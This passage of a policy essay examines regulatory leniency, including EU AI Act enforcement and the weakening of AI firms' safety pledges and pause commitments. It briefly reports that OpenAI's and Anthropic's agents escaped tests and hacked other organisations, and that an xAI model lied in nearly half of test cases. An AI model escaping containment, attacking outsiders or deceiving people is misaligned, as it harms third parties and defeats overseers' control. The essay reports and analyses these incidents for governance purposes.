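Price wrote in 2017, before the TikTok dispute, but his account offers the providers little support. Their best argument falls under the first heading, because the department told each provider that it had not violated the law, which goes further than a typical no-action letter. But on Price's account, a well-advised company could not rely on a reading of the law that no agency could reasonably adopt. Rozenshtein makes the same point about the providers, which showed that they understood the Act when they cut TikTok off. Trump's first order also stated that it created no enforceable rights.

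None of the other exceptions fits. The Act's prohibition applies directly to the providers, so their violations are not secondary. Congress did not block enforcement, and the policy lasted about a year.

Price's concern for unsophisticated people is appealing, but it has the awkward result of least protecting the companies that can best afford to investigate a promise, even if they relied on it just as heavily. Giving them more protection seems worse, though, because large companies are also the most able to negotiate with a president for permission to ignore a law.

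### Marijuana and the spending ban

Federal marijuana policy is a useful comparison because the executive and Congress each promised leniency, in different forms. Selling marijuana is a federal crime, even in the many states that have legalized it. In an August 2013 memorandum, Deputy Attorney General James Cole told federal prosecutors to concentrate on certain priorities and generally to leave alone people who followed state law, provided that the state regulated the trade effectively. The memorandum guaranteed nothing, but Colorado's state-legal market soon reached about $700 million in yearly sales.

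In January 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the Cole memorandum. He needed no one's consent, and the businesses that had relied on it had no obvious legal remedy. Courts had already rejected defendants' arguments that they had relied on the department's earlier marijuana guidance.

Congress had meanwhile given some of these businesses better protection. From December 2014 it barred the Justice Department from spending money to prevent listed states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. The department argued that the ban protected only state officials, but in *United States v. McIntosh* (2016) the Ninth Circuit held that defendants who had complied with state law could use it to stop their prosecutions. Sessions could not withdraw the spending ban as he had withdrawn the memorandum, and Congress renewed it in 2018.

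The ban covered only medical marijuana, so it did not protect Colorado's recreational shops. It was also temporary, because Congress attached it to annual spending bills. The Ninth Circuit warned that if Congress restored the funding, prosecutors could charge people for what they had done while the ban was in force. A seller therefore needed Congress to keep renewing the ban until the statute of limitations ran out.

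Price thinks courts should sometimes prevent such delayed prosecutions. When Congress blocks enforcement, protecting people who relied on that block does not let the executive override the legislature. This argument is persuasive, particularly for small dispensaries, whose owners may not know the difference between repealing a law and refusing to fund its enforcement.

TikTok's providers had no equivalent of the spending ban. Some Democrats in Congress offered to work with Trump on a law giving TikTok more time, but Executive Functions reports that the administration showed no interest. Such a law would have removed most of the companies' legal risk.

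### DACA

Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, or DACA, shows how courts respond when the government withdraws leniency that people have built their lives around. The Obama administration created the programme in 2012 for immigrants who had come to the country illegally as children. It gave them renewable two-year promises not to deport them and made them eligible for work permits. More than 700,000 people received it. To apply, they had to tell the government who they were, where they lived and when they had arrived. Officials said they would not generally pass this information on for enforcement, but reserved the right to change that policy without notice.

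The Trump administration moved to end DACA in 2017. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that it had done so unlawfully. The government relied on *Chaney*, but the majority held that the Court could review the withdrawal because DACA was more than a decision not to enforce and also gave people access to work permits and other benefits. The Court found that officials had failed to consider how people had relied on the programme, or whether to end the benefits but keep the protection from deportation.

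As with PredictIt's letter, the government had to give adequate reasons for ending DACA but did not have to keep its promise. The majority accepted that officials could end the program and might conclude that other interests outweighed recipients' reliance on it. Price would go further on one point, barring the government from using applicants' information to deport them. Officials could still enforce the law against them but would have to find them some other way.

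*Regents* would probably help TikTok's providers less than it helped DACA's recipients. That case was about ending a programme of benefits, whereas a new attorney general who sued Oracle would be enforcing a statute. Oracle could raise its reliance on the department's letter only as a defence, and it would have to persuade a judge that a company with its legal resources had reasonably believed a letter that contradicted an Act of Congress.

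## Regulators' promises of leniency to AI companies

Regulators have mostly offered AI companies more modest leniency than the letters TikTok's service providers relied on, which contradicted a statute. They have limited it to one product or a fixed period. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, made the offer open to the most companies. It told AI companies that if they signed a voluntary code, it would treat them as acting in good faith while they implemented it. That promise expired in August 2026, and by December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations of two companies that had signed.

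### What the Commission promised

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over the model. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Only 23 days earlier, the Commission had published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that gave companies a recognized way to meet them.

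Few companies could have adopted the whole code in that time, so the European Commission used a Q&A to reassure signatories about the first year. If they did not carry out every commitment immediately, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, would not consider them to have broken the code and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". It would assume good faith and help them comply fully. From 2 August 2026, however, the Commission would enforce all the duties with fines.

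The European Commission was more guarded in a separate FAQ for companies considering signing the code. It wrote only that the AI Office "will not necessarily consider" such a company to have broken the code, and it left out the promise about violations of the Act. A cautious lawyer who read both pages would have relied on the weaker wording.

Neither version suspended the Act. The assurance covered signatories that were slow to implement the code, but not companies that had not signed. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories to the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign (Khayat, *AI Act*). Companies that do not sign must find another way to show that they comply, and they may get more requests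 for information and model access. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

The Commission gave up less than its wording suggests. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, pointed out that the Commission would not have full investigative powers until August 2026. Its power to fine also began only then. The Commission was therefore promising not to use powers that, for a year, it mostly did not have. The assurance would matter chiefly if the Commission later tried to fine a company for its conduct during that year.

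### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now fine a provider up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the company must have broken the rules intentionally or negligently, and the Commission must consider the company's commitments under the code when setting the amount. Signing the code may therefore still reduce a company's fine, even though the first-year assurance has ended.

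The AI Office wanted to avoid the appearance of an abrupt change in August. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes the Office's regular technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers where talks are not enough. Those powers include ordering a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

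The first reported use of the new powers came within weeks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the Commission had sent some developers of the most advanced models requests for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She said the Commission had not needed to ask every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

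In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

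The Commission may not have jurisdiction. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or from the end of a continuing violation. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time spent in court. If a company broke the rules in July 2026 and the Commission asked about it that October, the deadline would move from July 2031 to October 2031, and further steps could extend it as far as July 2036. The current commissioners' term ends in 2029, so the legal risk could outlast them, as with TikTok's providers.

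### Whether the promise would hold in court

OpenAI disclosed its agent's breach in July 2026, so the breach must have happened while the first-year assurance was still in effect. If the Commission tried to fine OpenAI, the company could argue that the assurance protected it.

This argument has a better chance under EU law than under American law. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectations, a court can hold an EU institution to an assurance that was precise, unconditional and consistent, came from an authorised and reliable source, and complied with the law. In the 1980s the doctrine helped a Dutch dairy farmer named Mulder, who had accepted an EU payment to stop producing milk for five years. When he wanted to start again, new rules gave production quotas only to farmers who had produced milk the year before, so he got none. In 1988 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules could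 not shut out farmers who had left the market at the EU's invitation, and in 1992 it held that the EU owed them damages.

Companies facing fines have found the doctrine harder to use. In *Schenker* (2013), a group of Austrian freight companies coordinated their prices after their lawyers advised them that this was legal and an Austrian court approved the arrangement under national law. The Court of Justice held that neither the advice nor the approval protected them from a fine under EU competition law. The Austrian authorities had no power to decide that a company had not broken EU law, so they could not create a legitimate expectation that it had not.

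A company could more reasonably rely on the AI Office's assurance than on an SEC staff letter, because the office was describing how it would do its own job and the Commission published the statement on its official website. The assurance also does not obviously contradict the Act, which says that the Commission "may" impose fines but does not require it to. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice accepted that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will use its discretion, it may not depart from them in a particular case without good reason.

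The main weakness of the Commission's assurance is that it is imprecise. The Commission published two versions, only one of which mentions violations of the Act, and did not define how long after signing still counted as "immediately". The assurance also applied only to companies that signed the code.

If the Commission fined a signatory only for being slow to implement the code in late 2025, the signatory would have a strong case, and could add that the fining power did not yet apply at the time. OpenAI's case would be much weaker because its agent escaped about a year after the code came out, when the company could hardly claim that it was still starting to implement it. The Commission could also argue that any weakness in OpenAI's risk assessment had continued after 2 August 2026, when the assurance no longer applied. The research exemption looks like a better defence for OpenAI.

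### Upstart's no-action letter

American regulators have usually dealt with AI companies one at a time. In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, gave its first no-action letter to Upstart, an online lender that used machine learning to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. Its model used applicants' education and employment history as well as their credit records. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex or age, among other things. A model can break that law without using an applicant's race, by relying on information closely linked to race.

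D'Angelo (2017), the official who signed the letter, wrote that staff had "no present intention" of recommending action against the model under the Act. The letter lasted three years but did not bind the Bureau. Staff could revoke it at any time for any reason, though they planned to let Upstart respond first. If Upstart broke the conditions, staff could also recommend action over its past conduct.

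In exchange, Upstart had to test its model for discrimination and send the results to the CFPB. It compared the model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional credit data and no machine learning. The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter* reported in 2019 that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants and that the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower (for example, 21% instead of 25%). Approvals rose by between 23% and 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Applicants with credit scores from 620 to 660 were about twice as likely to get a loan under Upstart's model.

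These results are encouraging but come from Upstart's own simulations, which the CFPB did not repeat. They also combine the effects of the extra data and the machine learning. A model that approves more people in every group can still leave a large gap between groups. Upstart reported no disparities that called for further analysis under its testing plan. But Relman Colfax (2024), a civil rights law firm that monitored Upstart under an agreement with two advocacy groups, later found lower approval rates for Black applicants. The firm found no evidence that the model used close stand-ins for race, but identified an alternative model that it thought would probably be workable and narrow the gap. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but disagreed with the one about the alternative model, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce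 Final Monitorship Report* (2024).

The CFPB renewed the letter in November 2020 for another three years, on stronger terms. This time the Bureau itself promised not to act against Upstart, and the promise also covered unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022).

The 2020 letter required Upstart to report significant changes to its model before making them. In April 2022, Upstart announced that it wanted to add many new variables, and the CFPB asked for more time to study them. Rather than wait, Upstart asked to end the arrangement, and the CFPB agreed in June. The CFPB stressed that it had never concluded that the model was legal. Upstart evidently valued the freedom to update its model more than protection from a lawsuit. Other AI companies may well make the same choice, since a regulator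 that has to review every major change will struggle to keep up with a product that changes every few months.

### The order against Rytr

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) showed a different kind of leniency when it released the AI company Rytr from an order it had already imposed. Rytr sold a writing assistant with a feature that produced customer reviews from very little input. In 2024 the FTC accused it of violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports the agency's allegations that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people deceive customers. Rytr settled without admitting liability. The resulting order banned it from offering any service that generates reviews and imposed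 record-keeping and reporting duties, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*.

Two Republican commissioners had dissented from the FTC's consent order against the AI company Rytr. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, objected to treating an AI tool as illegal merely because people might misuse it. By December 2025 Ferguson chaired the FTC, and its only other commissioner was also a Republican. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that the two commissioners set the order aside on 22 December.

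The FTC set aside its Rytr order because it concluded that the facts in the original complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5, and that the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the FTC to review its past orders for such burdens. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that this was the first order the FTC set aside as a result.

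Ferguson's objection has some merit, because a business might honestly use such a tool to help a satisfied customer write a review. It is much harder to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC could perhaps have narrowed the order to high-volume use.

The decision includes no promise to Rytr about future enforcement. The FTC said it would still pursue companies that use AI to break the law, as Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* notes. If Rytr offered the feature again, a later majority could bring a new case, but it would have to start from the beginning and generally could not fine Rytr for a first violation of Section 5. A reversal would therefore threaten Rytr's product more than its finances.

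### Utah's agreements and the proposed federal waivers

Utah has given its regulators explicit authority to be lenient. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created an office that can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies that want to test an AI product. An agreement limits how the company can use the product and lists the safeguards it must adopt. In return, the state can reduce the company's fines or give it time to correct a violation before any penalty applies. The agreements are temporary, with an initial term of one year.

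The office signed its first agreement in late 2024 with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers and risked breaking the rules on who can practise therapy. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could work on its own. Legislators also drew on what the office learned about mental health chatbots to write a 2025 law that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what companies can do with users' data.

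These agreements resemble the thrifts' contracts in *Winstar* in that a statute authorizes them, both sides sign, and the company accepts obligations in return. But the state can leave these agreements more easily. The office can end a company's participation early, and the Act itself expires in July 2027, under an extension the legislature passed in 2025. A company that lost its agreement would therefore find it hard to claim damages, but it would have a good argument against full penalties for what it had done under the agreement, since the state had lawfully promised to reduce them. An agreement also binds only Utah, so a harmed patient could still sue and federal agencies could still enforce federal law.

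Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. Companies could ask for waivers of federal rules that hindered an AI product. A waiver would last two years and, with renewals, up to ten. The White House's science and technology office would run the programme and could overrule an agency that refused a request. Like an SEC exemptive order, a waiver would free the company from the rule itself. But the bill appears not to have become law, so companies that want federal leniency still depend on agencies' existing powers.

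| Leniency | How a later official could undo it | Protection for past conduct |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's first-year assurance | It has already expired | Probably, for slow implementation of the code |
| Upstart's 2017 letter | Staff could revoke it at any time | No binding protection |
| Rytr's release from its order | A new FTC majority could bring a new case | Little needed, since the FTC generally cannot fine a first violation |
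| Utah's agreements | The office could end one early, or the legislature could repeal the Act | Probably, within the agreement's terms |

### Is leniency worth it?

The best argument for leniency is that regulators learn from it. Without the no-action letter, the CFPB would probably not have received two years of comparisons between Upstart's model and a traditional one. But the information was incomplete, and Relman Colfax, which had no power to offer leniency, found a problem that Upstart's reports had not shown. A regulator that offers leniency in exchange for data should insist on the right to check that data independently.

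The evidence on investment is weaker. Upstart went public in December 2020, just after the CFPB renewed its letter, and was initially valued at $1.88 billion. The following year its bank partners made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion. However, the CFPB noted in a policy statement in the Federal Register (2025) that other companies had similar models without letters. Those companies were evidently willing to invest anyway, so the letter may mostly have shifted business from them to Upstart.

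Leniency may also encourage companies to cooperate early. Most of the leading developers signed the European code, but they had other reasons, such as simpler paperwork and fewer requests for information. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, volunteered documents and still received formal demands, which may make other companies less willing to volunteer information. But an assurance that protected signatories even after serious incidents would have done the public more harm than good.

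The main objection to these promises is that they treat companies unequally. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that the Commission was creating a two-tier system that shielded signatories even if they did not comply and left everyone else exposed. The warning was fair in principle, but the Commission could not fine either group that year, so their treatment differed less than it seemed. The objection is stronger in Upstart's case, because some outsiders read the letter as official confirmation that its model was legal.

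Lost deterrence is harder to measure. Suppose that following the European code costs a company €2 million a month. A signatory that waited the whole year would save €24 million, while a more careful competitor that started at once would spend it. The Commission expected good faith but set no deadlines within the year, so a company could delay a long time before anyone could show that it was abusing the promise. There seems to be no published evidence on whether any did. The summer's incidents do not show whether the promise weakened deterrence, since the companies might have tested their models the same way under threat of a fine.

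The CFPB tried to fix favouritism with a new policy in January 2025. It would publish each application and invite the applicant's competitors to apply for the same relief. It would never give a letter on a topic to just one firm, and recipients could not advertise their letters. A letter would lapse if the product changed too much, unless the CFPB had approved an amended letter. The CFPB withdrew the policy that May, according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), which left only four months to see whether leniency could work on equal terms.

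## Company pledges at the White House and in Seoul

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many of the same companies went further and promised to stop work on a model if they could not make it safe enough. Neither set of pledges includes a penalty for breaking them.

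### The White House commitments

In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies promised to:

1. have staff and outside experts attack their models to look for dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking (red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) against hackers and disloyal staff;
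4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and proper uses of significant new models;
7. prioritize research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. An auditor could find out whether a company restricts its model weights to staff who need them for their jobs, but would find it much harder to say what counts as failing to "empower" a safety team. Most AI companies would probably have worked on the eighth commitment anyway, since they can make money in medicine and energy.

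The July 2023 promises about particular models also had a large gap. They covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals could release new models that the promises did not cover. The September version covers any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not specify whose regulations count, or whether a single commitment ends when a law covers only that one. A company could argue that the EU's AI Act has already replaced its promise to publish reports, or that the promise lasts until the US Congress acts. Nobody has authority to settle the question, so each company can choose the reading it prefers. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive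 order on AI, but that did not cancel the commitments.

### What sixteen companies disclosed

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani tried to measure compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage of the original text. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. They looked for evidence that the 16 companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They used an AI search tool to supplement their own reading.

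Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed 76% of the time, which the paper calls substantial. But two people awarding points by coin toss would agree half the time, so the scoring involved a good deal of judgment. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, high scores partly reflect what companies would have done anyway.

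Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The body of the paper gives an average of 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets no points in the text but full marks in a table. Companies scored best on watermarking, averaging 92%, mainly because those that make no audio or images received full marks by default. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

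A low score is weak evidence of bad conduct, because the researchers counted a lack of public information as failure. Except in the sixth commitment, the companies had not promised to tell the public how they were meeting their pledges. A company with excellent security might say little about it, since the details could help a thief, so the 17% does not show that most companies left their weights unprotected.

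A high score does not prove good conduct either, because a company could earn a point by describing a practice, and the researchers did not inspect offices or test security. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when the company's other actions undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

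The study is better evidence of how much outsiders can see. As Schelling pointed out, staking one's reputation on a promise works only if others can tell whether one kept it. For nearly half of the indicators, outsiders could not find even a statement from the company that it had kept its promise.

A February 2024 pledge by 27 technology companies to combat deceptive AI content about elections had similar problems. Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that 85% of them gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Fewer than half submitted a progress report for the pledge's own website, and only 12 replied to the Brennan Center, a policy institute. Companies evidently find it harder to ignore a senator than a research group, so a pledge may work better if an official regularly asks about it.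 The Brennan Center took the answers at face value, however, because it had no way to verify most of them.

### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company had chosen that level. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

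The Seoul commitments improved on the White House ones because outsiders could check whether a document existed by a certain date, and because the companies had named a situation in which they would have to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

The companies also noted that their approaches "may evolve in the future", in which case they would publish the changes and their reasons. This applies to all eight paragraphs of the commitments, including the promise to stop. A company can therefore argue that it may drop that promise without breaking the Seoul commitments, as long as it publicly explains why.

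The Midas Project (2025), an AI watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not fully met the pledge by the deadline, among them Meta, Mistral and xAI. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, repeats these results and divides the ten into four that partly complied and six that fell short. The Midas Project judged the content of the frameworks as well as their timing, so Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework a week before the summit.

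Four more companies later signed. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The other eight signatories, including all three from China, had published no framework, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports.

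Several of the published frameworks left out part of what the companies had promised. METR found that nine of the twelve contained conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight for halting its development. Amazon's and xAI's covered deployment only, and Cohere's covered neither.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers admit that the criteria are demanding for a young field. But a company that copied the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could do far better without devising new commitments. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major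 decisions like pausing development, which makes it almost impossible to show that a company has broken a commitment.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly justifying the change. The Seoul commitments allowed companies to depart from them only if they publicly explained why. Zhu's study of successive frameworks, described earlier, suggests that companies often gave no such explanation.

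### Promises withdrawn, late or disputed

On 4 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit, Google removed one of its best-known pledges from its AI principles (Fortune, 2025). It had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. In a post quoted by Fortune, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a "global competition" for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

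Google at least changed the pledge openly, but nobody outside the company could hold it to the original. The employees who had demanded the pledge were the only people who might have been able to enforce it.

A month later, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed references to the White House commitments from its website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). There is no evidence that the deletion changed what Anthropic did. In a paper published that August, Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that matched each of its commitments to its actions. Still, a company that stops mentioning a promise makes it harder for outsiders to ask about it.

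The disputes over Google's model documentation are mostly about timing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, until mid-April, saying the first release was experimental. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google said it was keeping them. The White House commitments require a report on each significant release but give no deadline, so a three-week delay is hard to call a clear breach. But a report is much less useful if it arrives after millions of people have started using the model.

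The argument resumed on 12 February 2026, when Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Model Republic, which shares the Midas Project's work, infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

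That inference is plausible but unproven. It also matters less than it seems, because the framework's condition is about performance, which had more than doubled on that test regardless of the underlying model. If Google ran the additional tests before the release, it may well have kept its promise, but users could not tell because Google had not published them.

xAI's lapse is easier to establish. In February 2025 it published a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders, and it promised a revised version within three months. The fuller version came out in August, about three months after xAI's own date and six months after the Seoul deadline. As described earlier, xAI then released a coding model that exceeded the framework's 50% limit on lying, and argued that the limit did not apply. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%. That complies with the rule, but a model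 that lies in almost half of the test's cases is hardly what most people would call honest.

### Four weakened pause commitments

The broadest recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain danger levels. Anthropic had dropped its pledge outright in February. Some companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

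Meta's change is notable because its earlier wording was so plain. In December 2025, METR still quoted Meta's promise that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk.

The institute is not neutral. It organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks. Seven outside experts graded the companies: the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. Several are prominent critics of the companies' approach to safety.

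Nine companies were graded on 37 indicators, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey, including all three that failed. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

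A different panel might well have given different grades, particularly since each expert could weigh the indicators as they liked. The finding about pause commitments depends much less on the graders' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. But "weakened or voided" covers everything from adding a condition to withdrawing the commitment completely, so the four companies are not equally to blame.

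Conditions that depend on competitors are a particular problem. If each company may relax its safeguards once a rival releases a similar model without them, the least cautious developer near the frontier would in effect set the standard for all of them, even if it had never promised anything.

### Results from the chemical industry

AI pledges are too recent, and AI companies too secretive, for anyone to measure the pledges' effect on safety. The chemical industry offers an older comparison. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association for chemical makers responded in 1989 by adopting Responsible Care, which set codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Members had to commit to the codes, but at first the association didn't require outside audits or set explicit penalties for ignoring the codes.

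*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using federal data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 American plants between 1987 and 1996. The study weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier to begin with, and after the programme started they improved more slowly than companies that stayed out.

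This is strong evidence against the idea that a shared code will raise standards by itself. It does not prove that joining made companies worse, since members may have differed from non-members in ways the data missed. One likely explanation is that a careless company could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. The association later required outside certification.

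King and Lenox could do this study only because the law required plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined, and they had many non-members for comparison. Researchers studying AI have few non-members to compare, since most of the leading American developers signed both sets of commitments, and they have no equivalent public record of how often each company's models cause or nearly cause serious harm. AI companies may also have stronger reasons to be careful than a chemical plant with slightly high emissions, because a single disaster could ruin them, but that would not help much if they underestimate the danger.

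## Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the easiest to follow of the four companies that weakened or voided a promise to pause, because it has kept past versions of its policy online. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to stop if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough. Anthropic now commits to stop in only two situations, neither of which looks likely to arise soon.

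### How the policy worked

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the ordinary models of 2023. ASL-3 called for stricter protection against misuse and theft once a model could, for example, give real help to someone making a biological weapon. ASL-4 and above were left largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to define them once it knew more about what such models could do.

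Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic was to test its models for dangerous abilities as it scaled them up. If a model reached a capability threshold and the company didn't have the safeguards required for the next level, it had to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

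A pause helps only if the company finds the danger in time. Anthropic therefore planned new tests whenever "effective compute" grew fourfold. This measure combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. The company also wanted a sixfold buffer between a model that passed the tests and one that would be dangerous. If a model trained with 1 unit of effective compute passes, the next test comes at 4 units, and with the buffer no model should be dangerous below 6, which leaves a 1.5-fold margin.

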